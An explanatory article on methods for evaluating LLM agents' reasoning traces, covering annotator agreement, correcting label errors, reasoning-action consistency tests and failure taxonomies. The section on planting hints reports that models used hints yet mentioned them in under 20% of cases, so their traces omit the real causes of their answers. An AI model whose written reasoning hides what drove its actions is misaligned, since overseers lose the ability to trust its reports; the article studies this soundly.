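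A majority vote can hide this kind of uncertainty. In Jeong and colleagues' check, 81 of 84 spans had a majority label, but all three people agreed on only 50. On the other 31, one person chose a different label, but the comparison with GPT-5 still treated the majority label as correct.

### Why consistent labels can still be wrong

Human labelling is slow, so researchers often check instead whether several LLMs agree. Gao and colleagues did both, and their results show how far the two checks can diverge. Each range covers three LLMs (Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro):

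| Level of Act-ONOMY | Two people | A person and an LLM | Two LLMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 actions | 0.81 | 0.66–0.79 | 0.69–0.85 |
| 46 subactions | 0.44 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.64–0.80 |
| 120 leaf categories | 0.27 | 0.27–0.33 | 0.59–0.76 |

At the leaf level, the LLMs agreed with each other about twice as well as they agreed with a person. Similar training data may have led them to label in similar ways, and all of them worked from the same written instructions. The samples also differ, with 90 quotes for comparing the two people with each other, 36 for comparing people with LLMs, and 523 passages for comparing the LLMs with each other. The 523 include only passages that all three LLMs picked out, so they exclude every case where the LLMs disagreed about what to label.

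LLMs can also agree less with each other than with people. On whether a trace contained backtracking, Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with people at kappas of 0.62 to 0.80, depending on the subject, but with the consensus of two other Gemini models at only 0.48 to 0.64. Agreement between LLMs is therefore not a reliable upper or lower limit on agreement with people. Comparing LLMs can still show whether a result depends on the choice of annotator. Roytburg and colleagues found that their ranking of the 12 models hardly changed when they replaced one judge with the majority of three.

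High reliability is also easy to mistake for accuracy. Zhao and colleagues used a split-half method to test whether each of their measures was stable. For every combination of model and task, they randomly split the trajectories in half and averaged the measure within each half. They then correlated the two sets of averages and adjusted the correlation, r, for the smaller samples using 2r/(1 + r). For planning's share of the labels, the adjusted correlation was 0.96.

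This shows that another batch of trajectories from the same model on the same task would give nearly the same average. It doesn't show that the labelled passages contain planning, because the same annotator labels both halves and makes the same mistakes in both. If the annotator labelled every sentence containing "I'll" as a plan, the two halves would still match closely, because some models write "I'll" more than others.

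In the trait study, for example, reflecting's share of the labels had a split-half reliability of 0.90 and passed all three tests for a stable trait. In the human check, however, the model and the person never labeled the same step as reflecting. The person used the label for only six steps and the model for two, which is too few to prove it worthless, but the 0.90 is no evidence that the label is sound.

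### How label errors distort a comparison

An annotator's *sensitivity* is the share of steps with a pattern that it labels correctly. Its *specificity* is the share of steps without the pattern that it correctly leaves alone. If a pattern really occurs in a share p of the steps, the annotator will on average report it in a share

q = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

If we treat the person's labels as correct, GPT-OSS-120B has a sensitivity of 7/11 (64%) and a specificity of 30/45 (67%) in the reconstructed planning table. At these rates, if an agent plans in 20 of 100 steps, GPT-OSS-120B would find about 13 of those 20 but also report planning in about 27 of the other 80, so the reported rate would be 39%.

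| True planning rate | Reported rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 33% |
| 20% | 39% |
| 40% | 45% |
| 100% | 64% |

If one agent plans in 40% of its steps and another in 20%, the first plans twice as often, but in the LLM's labels it appears to plan only about 15% more often. An agent that never plans appears to plan in a third of its steps.

The order of the agents survives, however. If the annotator makes errors at the same rates on every agent, a higher true rate always gives a higher reported one, and with enough steps even a gap of six points stands out from the noise. That is the best defence of large studies with noisy labels. Zhao and colleagues mostly need to know which models plan more than others, and they have nearly a million steps. (Their measures are shares and sequences of labels, so the figures in the table don't carry over to them exactly.)

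If the error rates are known, an evaluator can work backwards to the true rate:

p = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For a reported rate of 45.5%, the corrected rate is (0.455 + 0.667 − 1) / (0.636 + 0.667 − 1), or 40%. Epidemiologists use the same correction for imperfect medical tests.

The correction magnifies any mistake in the error rates. With the same sensitivity, a reported rate of 45% corresponds to a true rate of 21% if specificity is 60%, and 52% if it is 75%. A check on 45 steps is too small to distinguish between those specificities. Sensitivity is even less certain because it rests on 11 steps, with a 95% interval of roughly 35% to 85%. That interval is probably too narrow, because it assumes that the steps are independent, and neighbouring steps of one trajectory usually aren't.

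The correction does not work for some labels. GPT-OSS-120B found none of the seven steps that the human coder labelled as evaluating, so its measured sensitivity is zero. This makes the formula's denominator negative, and the correction would make an agent that evaluated more appear to evaluate less.

### Errors that differ between agents

If the annotator's error rates differ between agents, the formula needs a separate pair of rates for each agent. Using one pair for all of them can be worse than leaving the figures uncorrected.

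Suppose that two agents both plan in 20% of their steps, but one is talkative and the other is terse. The annotator wrongly labels 40% of the talkative agent's other steps as planning, and 25% of the terse agent's. With a sensitivity of 64% for both, the reported rates are 45% and 33%, a gap of 12 points between agents that plan equally often. If the evaluator then corrects both rates using a specificity of 67%, they become 38% and −2%, which widens the false gap to 40 points and makes one rate impossible.

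Differences like this are likely in practice. Zhao and colleagues found that models differ consistently in style, with GPT-4o writing in full sentences and the GPT-5 Codex models in clipped notes full of numbers and technical terms. An annotator that looks for plans in the wording will have more to find in the full sentences. A human check of eight trajectories can't show whether the annotator's errors vary across 80 models, so the defence that noisy labels still rank agents correctly remains untested in that study.

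### A minimum check

The failures in these studies suggest what an evaluator should do before publishing a comparison based on pattern labels:

1. Settle the categories, the instructions and the annotator's prompt on one set of traces, and test them on another.
2. Draw the test episodes at random from every agent in the comparison, on the same tasks. If rare labels need extra examples, record how they were chosen and weight the results to match the full data.
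3. Have at least two people label the sample independently, without seeing the annotator model's labels. If the model has to find the passages itself, so should they.
4. For each label, publish the four-cell table for the two people and for each person and the model. Readers can then calculate kappa, sensitivity and specificity for themselves.
5. Test the statistic that the evaluation will report. Good agreement on presence doesn't justify publishing counts.
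6. Compare the annotator's error rates between agents before correcting anything, and calculate the uncertainty by resampling whole episodes, not single steps.

The sample has to be larger than most of those described here. To measure a sensitivity of about 64% to within ten percentage points, an evaluator needs about 90 steps that contain the pattern. If the pattern occurs in a fifth of steps, the evaluator has to label about 450 steps per agent. This takes a few days for two or three agents. An evaluator with 80 models would have to label 36,000 steps, and might do better to check only the agents that the study's main claims depend on.

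## Whether the written reasoning matches the actions

Even accurate pattern labels describe only the text of a trace. They don't show whether a plan the agent wrote led to its next action. The model's provider may hide the reasoning or show only a summary. The agent may write one thing and do another. Or the text may match the action but have no effect on it, because the agent would have done the same without writing anything.

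### Hidden and summarised reasoning

*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026), a study of how models reason about other people's beliefs, left OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini out of an analysis of response length because their real reasoning is not public. MTR-Bench's table of reasoning patterns also leaves out o3-mini, which had the highest overall accuracy, and covers only three open-weight models, so there is no evidence on whether o3-mini planned or verified more than the others.

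Evaluators can ask a model to explain itself instead. MTR-Bench's prompts ask for an explanation before each action, while *MIRA* (2026), which describes a system in which an LLM guides a learning agent, asked for one afterwards if the model showed no reasoning. An explanation written afterwards is new text from a model that already knows its answer, so it may not describe how the model reached that answer. Summaries can omit steps, so if a summary mentions one of six checks, an annotator model will count only one.

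### Comparing the stated decision with the action

The invented trace from the six-player puzzle ended with "I'll ask about 1, 2 and 4." The agent's action matches that decision if it then writes "My Query: 1,2,4", but not if it writes "My Query: 4,5,6". A program can easily compare the query with the decision, but it first has to find the decision in the text.

Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, shows that the measured rate of mismatch between reasoning and action depends heavily on how the stated decision is identified. LLM agents played Texas Hold'em poker and wrote out their reasoning before acting. A program that searched the reasoning for phrases such as "should raise" counted 26.4% of Claude Haiku 4.5's stated decisions as contradicting its actions, and 22.0% of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's. When the program read the decision from a labelled line instead, the rates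 were 0.7% and 1.8%. The agents often discussed several actions before choosing, and the phrase search frequently picked out the wrong one.

The low rates are still weak evidence about planning. The agent wrote its action immediately after its decision, in the same response, so it had little chance to change its mind. Checking whether the agent follows a plan for the next three turns would be a harder test.

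Wang also checked whether the agent's decisions followed from its reasoning. The agent wrote down its equity (roughly, its chance of winning the hand), the pot odds (the cost of staying in as a share of the resulting pot), a rule, and a decision. The rule was to fold if equity was below the pot odds, raise if it was more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise call. In one hand, Haiku gave an equity of 0.42 and pot odds of 0.167, which requires a raise, but it called because it considered the hand marginal. Haiku misapplied the rule in 11.3% of its decisions, almost always by being too cautious, and DeepSeek-Reasoner did so in 3.1%. Telling Haiku to apply the rule mechanically roughly halved its error rate.

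Wang describes these cases as invalid inferences from the agent's own premises. But the prompt supplied the rule word for word, and the rule is crude for poker, so Haiku may have been using its own judgement instead of reasoning badly. In either case, the numbers Haiku wrote down did not determine its actions.

An actor can also follow a plan while understanding the situation differently from the planner. *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) examines agents in which a planner LLM sets sub-goals and an actor LLM carries them out. With the same model in both roles, planner and actor disagreed about the state of the environment at a rate of 26.5% for Opus 5 and 41.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Of the cases where the actor followed every sub-goal, 82.9% contained at least one such disagreement. Replacing screenshots with text lowered the rates to 9.6% and 2.5%, so much of the problem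 lay in reading the screen.

Some models correctly judge what they should do but don't do it. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) compares a model's judgement of whether it needs a tool with whether it calls one. The gap is the share of cases where the model judged correctly but acted wrongly, minus the share where it judged wrongly but acted correctly. On tasks that all required a tool, the gap was 42.58 percentage points for the instruct version of Qwen3-235B and 1.96 for the version that reasons before answering.

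### Cutting, replacing and swapping the trace

Researchers test whether an agent's written reasoning affects its action by changing the reasoning, keeping everything else the same, and checking whether the action changes.

*Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) tested agents that had to move unlocked log files to an archive without touching locked ones. The first message listed which files were locked. Later messages said that a file's lock had changed, but not whether it was now on or off, so the agent had to work that out from the history. Over whole episodes, 22.8% of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file targeted a locked one when it acted without reasoning, compared with about 2% when it reasoned before each command.

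That comparison doesn't show whether the content of the reasoning mattered, because writing more text also gives a model more computation. Mouseli and Moayedi therefore took 400 saved decisions per model and varied only the text before the command. These are the attempts that were aimed at a locked file:

| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 of 43 (49%) | 21 of 52 (40%) |
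| Dots, to the same length as the model's reasoning | 27 of 58 (47%) | 21 of 53 (40%) |
| Reasoning from another episode | 23 of 28 (82%) | 10 of 25 (40%) |
| A correct table of the files and locks | 32 of 101 (32%) | 20 of 128 (16%) |
| The model's own reasoning | 3 of 52 (6%) | 2 of 46 (4%) |

The dots made no clear difference, so the benefit came from the content of the reasoning, not its length. The table of locks helped much less than the model's own reasoning, although it contained every fact the model needed. The table also led to more attempts, so Qwen3-8B made more errors in total with it than with no text.

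Another test swapped the reasoning between paired histories that differed only in whether one file was locked. With its own reasoning, Qwen3-8B never moved the file when it was locked. With the reasoning written for the unlocked version, it moved the locked file in 43 of 114 pairs, almost as often as it moved the file when it was unlocked (45). Editing only the sentences about the lock changed the model's action in one pair, so the action seems to have followed the trace's conclusion more than the facts leading up to it. A pattern label on one of those factual sentences could therefore be correct even if the sentence had no effect on the action.

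When the file's lock had changed during the episode, swapping the reasoning still redirected Qwen3-8B's actions but had little effect on Qwen3.5-9B's. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) also reports that, in grid worlds described in text, agents' actions followed reasoning transplanted from other decisions.

An agent can be more useful if it doesn't always follow its written reasoning. *Agentic Critical Training* (2026) gave models 400 choices between two actions in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and inserted a plausible but wrong argument for the worse action. The original model followed the argument 81.75% of the time, while a version trained with the paper's method followed it 28.25% of the time. By a swap test, the trained model's text has less influence on its actions, but the model is more useful because it more often rejects a bad argument. Removing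 the trained model's own reasoning lowered its accuracy only from 86.5% to 80.75%, so it could make most of the correct choices without writing anything.

Cutting a model's reasoning short can overstate how much that reasoning affects its decisions. *Why2Speak* (2026) tested models that decide whether to intervene or stay silent. Cutting their reasoning short changed many decisions, but filling the gap with neutral text of the same length changed even more. Much of the effect therefore came from disturbing the format. Restoring the first half of the real reasoning moved the decisions back towards the original ones, so the content had some influence, which the paper describes as modest.

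*Project Ariadne* (2026) proposes a more targeted change, replacing one step with a contradictory one and letting the agent rewrite everything after it. If the final answer stays the same, the evaluator has to read the new steps, because the agent may have corrected the error instead of ignoring the step.

### Planting a hint

A model's written reasoning can influence its action and still leave out other influences. To test for this, researchers put a hint toward a particular answer in the prompt. If the model switches to that answer, it has probably used the hint, and the researchers check whether its reasoning mentions it. According to *Mind the GAP* (2026), a study of safety in tool calls, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that models mentioned the hints they used in fewer than 20% of cases.

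The sample dialogue in the Find the Impostors prompt ends with "My Answer: 1,2,3,4", which is something like a hint. An evaluator could change that line to "My Answer: 2,3,5,6" in half of the episodes and see whether the agents' guesses change with it. If they do, and the agents present those guesses as deductions in their traces, the traces omit the real reason. The test needs many episodes because agents also change their answers at random.

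### Trace length and problem difficulty

Evaluators sometimes treat a long trace as a sign that the model worked hard on a difficult problem. Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption with mazes in *Performative Thinking?*. The number of operations that A*, a standard shortest-path algorithm, needs to solve a maze gives an exact measure of its difficulty. They trained a model with about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes, each with a record of the algorithm's steps and the solution.

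On new mazes from the same generator, the model found a correct path 80% of the time, and its traces tended to be longer when A* needed more steps. On mazes from a very different generator, the relationship disappeared. The model solved only five of 100 grids with no walls, and on some of the easiest it kept writing until the 32,000-token limit. Palod and colleagues conclude that trace length depends on how much a problem resembles the training data, not on how hard it is.

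This shows that a longer trace doesn't necessarily mean more useful work, but a small model trained only on mazes is weak evidence about how LLM agents behave. The model also failed most of the problems without walls, so some of its long traces may reflect failure to find a solution. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* found that more elaborate deliberation went with more contradictions in LLM agents, which is another reason not to treat length as a sign of quality.

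Incomplete traces can still be informative. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) labelled the mental processes in traces from mathematics problems and found that hypothesis generation took up more of the text as problems became harder. The content of a trace can reflect difficulty even if its length doesn't. Mouseli and Moayedi's swaps also suggest that a trace can be a good guide to the next action. A clearly stated conclusion may be enough to predict what an agent will do, but explaining why it did so requires a trace that includes the real causes, which the hint tests show are often omitted.

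### How much a query can reveal

Evaluators can avoid these problems by scoring only the actions. In Find the Impostors, a good query is one whose reply is likely to rule out many candidates.

After the query "1,2,3" returns 0, 25 of the 50 possible assignments remain. Each next query divides them into those that would produce a reply of 0 and those that would produce a 1. If a share *p* would produce a 0, the expected information in bits is

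H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

A yes-or-no question provides one bit of information, the maximum, when it splits the remaining possibilities evenly, and none when the agent could already work out the answer.

| Next query | Candidates left if the reply is 0 | Candidates left if the reply is 1 | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,2,3 again | 25 | 0 | 0 bits |
| 1,2,4 | 17 | 8 | 0.90 bits |
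| 4,5,6 | 9 | 16 | 0.94 bits |
| 1,4,5 | 13 | 12 | 1.00 bits |

The query "1,2,4" yields only 0.04 bits less information than "4,5,6", even though the agent has already asked about players 1 and 2. The best query, "1,4,5", also includes a player from the first group, so an evaluator who counted every overlap as a mistake would penalise the best available move.

Using the expected information keeps luck out of the score. If the agent asks about 4,5,6, a reply of 1 provides 0.64 bits and a reply of 0 provides 1.47, but the query is equally good in both cases.

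A high score on this turn is not evidence of planning, because an agent that picked at random from the 20 possible queries would average 0.90 bits, the same as "1,2,4". The score would be more useful over a whole episode, especially for detecting queries that provide no information. The score also doesn't show whether the agent understood the replies, but an evaluator can check whether the final answer fits all of them. An answer that contradicts a reply shows that the agent misread or ignored it.

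Repeating a query adds no information here because the replies are always accurate, but it can be useful in a noisy environment. Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, gave five models a fixed number of simulated laboratory measurements, which they could use to test new candidates or re-test promising ones. Three of the models used most of their measurements on re-tests. Giving the models a list of untried candidates reduced re-testing, which suggests that they had few new candidates of their own to test.

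### Exploration and exploitation errors

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents*, score every move an agent makes on a grid. Some cells contain tasks, which the agent can complete only after finishing others. The agent *explores* by entering new cells and *exploits* what it knows by going to a task that is ready to complete. What it should do depends on what it has found:

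| What the agent has found | What it should do |
|---|---|
| No task that is ready | Explore |
| The final goal, ready to complete | Go to the goal |
| Another task that is ready, and no new cells to enter | Go to the task |
| Another task that is ready, and new cells to enter | Either |

A move is an error if it brings the agent no closer to any of its permitted targets. But an agent between two targets could pace back and forth forever and always be approaching one of them. Park and colleagues therefore add a *stale score*, which they calculate from the moves since the agent last made progress:

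S = c + e + n

Here *c* is the number of loops the agent has closed, *e* is the number of times it has crossed the same boundary between two cells after the first two crossings, and *n* is the number of times it has visited the same cell after the first two visits. When there are several targets, any move that raises S is an error. If an agent paces between two cells, its third crossing raises *e* from 0 to 1, so the program flags that move.

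Across 13 models, exploration error (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success rates, and exploitation error for 0.6%. Exploitation may still be important. An agent can't reach a goal it hasn't found, so the task itself links exploration to success, and an agent that finds little has few chances to make exploitation errors. When an agent may either explore or exploit, an error counts towards both rates, so they aren't fully separate.

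The measure is more useful for diagnosing an agent than for ranking models. Giving GPT-4.1 an organised record of the map and tasks raised its success rate from 63.0% to 92.6% and cut its exploration error from 0.297 to 0.053, which suggests that it had been losing track of where it had gone. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both succeeded every time, but Gemini explored more in the second half of its episodes. Park and colleagues warn against using the error rates alone to compare overall quality, because each agent's path determines which situations it faces.

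### Speed, loops and memory in TIDE

*TIDE* (2026) provides three measures that don't require a correct path for comparison. The first, *area under variation* (AUV), rewards early success. If P(t) is the share of tasks solved within *t* turns and T is the turn limit, then

AUV = (1/T) Σ [P(t) + P(t + 1)] / 2

where the sum runs from t = 0 to T − 1. It works much like MTR-Bench's average over limits of 5, 10 and 15 turns, but it uses every turn. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both solved 80.7% of the ALFWorld tasks, but their AUVs were 59.0% and 62.9%, so Gemini tended to solve them sooner.

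The *loop ratio* is the share of an agent's actions that repeat earlier ones without making progress. A cycle is a series of actions that returns the environment to an earlier state, and it counts as a loop if the agent immediately repeats it. Suppose an agent in a maze presses a blocked button five times in a row and makes five useful moves. The first press may have been a reasonable experiment, so only the other four of the ten actions count, and the loop ratio is 40%.

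The paper reports that larger models in the same family consistently loop less, but its FrozenLake results include an exception. In this game of crossing a grid without falling into holes, the loop ratio was 32.0% for Qwen3-4B-Instruct and 37.7% for the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct.

The loop ratio can also miss repetition. In Find the Impostors, a query never changes the secret, so every query is a complete cycle. An agent that sent "1,2,3" twice in a row would be counted as looping, but one that alternated between "1,2,3" and "4,5,6" would not, because no cycle immediately follows an identical one. The information calculation would detect both kinds of repetition, since every repeated query provides zero bits.

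TIDE's third measure, the *memory index*, is an agent's AUV with the history minus its AUV without it. It was negative for several models in FrozenLake, where the current observation contains everything the agent needs, apparently because the old turns distracted them. In web shopping, where agents need to remember what they have seen, the history generally helped.

These measures describe what went wrong more reliably than why. On OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks, the agent UI-TARS-72B-DPO had an AUV of 5.3% on episodes with loops and 26.3% on those without. Loops may have caused some of the failures, but a task that is too hard for an agent can also make it loop, so preventing loops wouldn't necessarily eliminate the difference.

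## Which reasoning patterns go with success

In MTR-Bench's pattern analysis, the two stronger models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, recalled the problem, verified their work and used feedback more often than the weaker R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. Li and colleagues conclude that these three abilities are "crucial" for multi-turn reasoning. But a comparison of three models is weak evidence that developers should train models to do more of all three, and the benchmark's own figures for the games contradict that advice.

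### R1 and QwQ-32B in the games

These are the results for Strategic Gaming, the class that includes Knight Battle. The first three columns give accuracy in per cent, and the rest give pattern labels per turn:

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Associate | Verify | Plan | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 73.0 | 62.7 | 57.7 | 7.0 | 4.1 | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| QwQ-32B | 70.0 | 56.3 | 46.0 | 8.7 | 5.4 | 4.1 | 3.1 |
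| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 39.4 | 24.4 | 15.3 | 8.1 | 2.8 | 4.0 | 2.9 |

R1 was more accurate than QwQ-32B at every difficulty but showed each of the four patterns less often. It also used feedback a third less often than the distilled model, which was about a quarter as accurate as R1 in the hard games. Each level has 300 games, so R1's three-point lead over QwQ-32B in the easy games could be chance, but its lead of nearly 12 points in the hard games probably isn't. Game length doesn't explain why R1 showed fewer patterns. In the hard games they won, R1 averaged 8.1 turns and QwQ-32B 7.6, so R1 would have fewer labels per game as well as per turn.

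In State Operation, the class that includes the maze, R1 was again the most accurate at every level and again had the fewest feedback labels, with 3.7 per turn compared with 4.3 for the distilled model and 5.5 for QwQ-32B.

The case for verification is stronger, because the distilled model, the least accurate of the three, had the lowest count in all four classes, but chance could still explain this. If a pattern had nothing to do with accuracy, the least accurate of three models would still have the lowest count one time in three. With four patterns unrelated to accuracy or to each other, this would happen for at least one of them about 80% of the time. The four classes aren't independent tests, since a model that seldom checks its work in one class will probably seldom do so in another. The distilled model was also trained differently from the other two, by imitating R1's outputs, which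 could have lowered both its accuracy and its verification count.

A better comparison would be between the games R1 won and those it lost. Li and colleagues could have made it with the same data, since their evaluator records the outcome and reasoning patterns of every episode, but their published counts combine wins and losses.

A larger set of models provides little evidence that more self-correction goes with more skill. Roytburg and colleagues ranked 12 reasoning models by accuracy and by how often they backtracked on mathematics, science and logic questions, and the two rankings imply a correlation of only about 0.1. The two least accurate models were QwQ-32B (51% correct), which backtracked the most of all 12, and Gemma-3-12B (49%), which backtracked the least.

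### Planning and success across 80 models

The trait study by Zhao and colleagues has far more models and uses real agent trajectories. From the labels and their order, it derives two traits. A *planful* model writes down its next move at nearly every step, and goes back to planning whenever it has evaluated something or made a decision. A *deliberate* model devotes a large part of each step to analysing the latest result. The study correlates each model's scores on these traits with its average success, and also with its release date:

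| Trait | Correlation with success | Correlation with release date |
|---|---|---|
| Planful | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Deliberate | 0.06 | −0.24 |
| "Responsible" (writes "we", "you", "please", "thanks") | −0.31 | −0.68 |

A correlation of 0.38 means planfulness accounts for about 14% (0.38²) of the variation in success between models. With 80 models, the 95% interval runs from about 0.17 to 0.55, so the link is unlikely to be chance. For deliberation, the interval runs from about −0.16 to 0.28, which rules out a strong link but not a weak one.

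Zhao and colleagues conclude that planfulness "directly aids task success" and that the other changes between generations of models are mostly a drift in style. The correlations can't support that distinction. Politeness is almost as strongly associated with failure as planning is with success, but it presumably doesn't cause failure. Older models were more polite and less capable, which is enough to produce the negative correlation. Newer models plan more and are more capable, which could likewise explain the correlation between planning and success.

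How much of the 0.38 would remain among models of the same age depends on how strongly success itself rises with release date. If *p* is planfulness, *s* success and *d* release date, the correlation with age held constant is

r(p, s | d) = [r(p, s) − r(p, d) × r(s, d)] / √[(1 − r(p, d)²)(1 − r(s, d)²)]

The published table of correlations doesn't include r(s, d). The link between planning and success would fall from 0.38 to 0.22 if r(s, d) were 0.5, and to 0.13 if it were 0.7.

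The correlation also compares trait scores from data adjusted for the task and the software around the model with a raw average of success. A model whose trajectories came mostly from easy benchmarks would therefore look more successful than it is. The sample behind the trait scores also balances successful and failed runs where possible. If the success averages come from that sample too, the balancing pulls them towards 50% and hides some of the real differences between models.

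Almost every OpenAI model scored below average on planfulness, including strong ones such as GPT-5.1. These models may plan as much as others, but in reasoning that OpenAI doesn't release. The score may also partly reflect how a model words its steps, since the annotator model agreed poorly with a person about which steps contained planning.

### Reflection at the end of failed repairs

Gao and colleagues, who created the Act-ONOMY taxonomy, looked for differences between successful and failed episodes of a single agent. They started with two episodes of SWE-agent, a program that repairs software. In the failed one, the labels for reflecting (examining one's own process) increased just before the agent submitted its work. They then labelled 32 episodes, half of them successful, and tested whether the difference recurred:

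| Measure | Successful | Failed | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflecting as a share of labels, last three turns | 2.8% | 9.5% | 6.7 points (1.2 to 12.2) |
| Reflecting as a share of labels, whole episode | 9.8% | 9.1% | −0.8 points (−4.1 to 2.6) |
| Episodes with a check against a known standard | 62.5% | 43.8% | −18.8 points (−50 to 18.8) |

Over the whole episode, the agent reflected about equally often whether it succeeded or failed, but it reflected more in the last three turns when it failed. The counts are small. If the last three turns averaged about 3.3 labels each, as in the first two episodes, they would have about ten labels in total. That would mean roughly one reflecting label in those turns per failed episode, and one for every three or four successful episodes.

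The agent also admitted it couldn't check something and then submitted anyway in four of the 16 failed episodes and one of the 16 successful ones. If the five cases had fallen at random, a split at least that uneven would occur about a third of the time. Successful episodes contained more checks, but this result is just as uncertain, because the interval includes a large difference in either direction.

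Even if the late reflection is real, it may be a result of failure rather than a cause. An agent whose repair has worked runs a test, sees it pass and submits, while an agent whose repair hasn't worked still has a problem to reflect on. If so, training the failing agent to reflect less would make its traces look more like those of successful episodes without making it better at repairing software.

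### Working back from failures

Evaluators can also start from the outcome, by reading failed episodes and naming what went wrong in each. Li and colleagues did this with 50 randomly chosen failures in MTR-Bench and describe five types:

- **State tracking collapse.** The agent reasons from an outdated state, such as the old password in Password Breaker after a wrong guess has changed it.
- **Hasty generalization.** It settles on a theory too early. In the maze, it might test the up and down buttons and assume that left and right work normally.
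- **Greedy planning.** It chooses the move that looks best now and overlooks what follows.
- **Inefficient exploration.** It asks questions that reveal little.
- **Logical constraint violation.** It breaks a rule of the task in a correctly formatted action.

The list is useful for suggesting which types of failure to look for, but it has no counts, so it can't show which type matters most. A sample of 50 will also miss some types. A type that accounts for 2% of failures has a 36% chance of not appearing.

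Two of the paper's examples are doubtful as causes of failure. For greedy planning, the paper describes a Knight Battle player that captures a piece and then loses to a counter-attack, but each side has only one piece, so the capture would have won the game. For inefficient exploration, the example is a query about players 1, 2 and 4 right after one about players 1, 2 and 3. In the six-player episode, that query was almost as informative as the recommended one about players 4, 5 and 6.

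The best-known failure taxonomy, MAST, covers systems in which several LLM agents work together. It comes from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025), whose first version analysed seven such systems on more than 200 tasks with six expert annotators. The conference version sorts 14 kinds of failure into faulty system design, misalignment between agents, and poor verification of the result. These categories are based on 150 traces, with a kappa of 0.88 between annotators, and more than 1,600 labelled traces were released. The kappa is good evidence that people can apply the labels consistently, but it doesn't show that the labels identify the causes of failure.

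*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) marks individual errors instead of whole episodes. Four annotators with software experience found 841 errors in 148 traces from web research and software repair. Of these, 42% were formatting errors or failures to follow instructions. That share may overstate how much poor compliance hurts agents, because the annotators rated about 44% of the errors in this group as low impact, and the researchers had added instructions to the software agent's prompt, such as limits on output length, partly to provoke errors. Since 144 of the 148 traces contained at least one error, knowing that a trace contains an error is almost no help in predicting whether the agent succeeded.

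TRAIL also tested whether LLMs could find the errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the eight models tested, scored 18% on the web traces and 5% on the software traces when it had to name both the kind of error and its location. Those models are old now, but anyone who uses a newer one to label failures still needs to repeat the test.

*TRACE* (Roy Chowdhury, Acikgoz and colleagues, ICML 2026) analysed about 10,000 trajectories from seven models on four benchmarks, including τ²-bench. It sorts failures into problems with plans and actions, monitoring progress, and evaluating the outcome, and maps each type to a skill such as state tracking or self-correction. The same failures recurred across benchmarks and model families, so they are probably not specific to one task. It is less certain that a failure shows the agent lacks the corresponding skill. For example, an agent that acts on an outdated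 password may be bad at tracking state in general, or the prompt may have explained the password rule badly.

Automated taxonomies can also reflect the labels suggested in the prompt. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), an LLM summarises how each agent contributed to a failed debate and then proposes labels for the failure. Its prompt lists ten labels to prefer, including "premature consensus" and "overconfidence", so their frequent use would be weak evidence that failures naturally fall into those categories.

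Evaluators should apply the same labels to successful episodes, because a fault that is equally common in both can't explain the difference. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) did this with MAST's labels for agents that conduct investigations:

| Label and model | Failed traces | Successful traces |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect verification, Gemini 3 Flash | 66% | 14% |
| Incorrect verification, Kimi-K2 | 83% | 43% |
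| Incorrect verification, GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 50% |
| Step repetition, Gemini 3 Flash | 71% | 59% |

Repetition was nearly as common when Gemini succeeded as when it failed, although someone who read only the failures would have blamed repetition slightly more often than verification. *How GUI Agents Fail* (2026), a study of agents that operate graphical interfaces, likewise found a detour or a loop in 663 of 1,294 successful runs (51%).

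Incorrect verification separates the two groups much better, but part of that gap may come from how the label is defined. If an agent checks a wrong answer and approves it, the check was incorrect by definition. An annotator who knows that the episode failed can infer the label from that, so annotators should ideally not see the outcome.

### Hard tasks, long episodes and newer models

Task difficulty can make a helpful habit look harmful. Suppose that reflection raises an agent's chance of success by ten percentage points on every task, and that the agent reflects mostly when a task is hard:

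| | With reflection | Without reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks solved | 18 of 20 (90%) | 64 of 80 (80%) |
| Hard tasks solved | 24 of 80 (30%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| All tasks solved | 42 of 100 (42%) | 68 of 100 (68%) |

An evaluator who pooled the tasks would conclude that reflection lowers success by 26 points.

*Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) reported that failed episodes were longer than successful ones for all three coding agents it studied, by 12.6% to 82.5%. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) found that harder tasks produced longer episodes for each of 19 agents, whatever the outcome. But among agents attempting the same task, those that succeeded took more steps than those that failed. Because task difficulty affects episode length, *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (2026) compares episodes of the same task.

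The reversed result doesn't prove that extra steps help, though. The comparison is between different agents on the same task, and the more capable agents may also be more thorough.

Longer episodes also have higher pattern counts simply because they have more turns in which a label can occur. If a label falls at random on 5% of turns, it will appear at least once in 26% of six-turn episodes and 54% of 15-turn ones. In most MTR-Bench puzzles, a failed episode runs to the turn limit while a successful one stops early, so failures will contain more of nearly every label. Using rates per turn removes most of this effect but not all of it, since an agent on its fourteenth turn has more feedback to discuss and more reason to doubt itself than one on its third. A fairer comparison would count labels only in the first few turns, before any of the compared episodes has ended.

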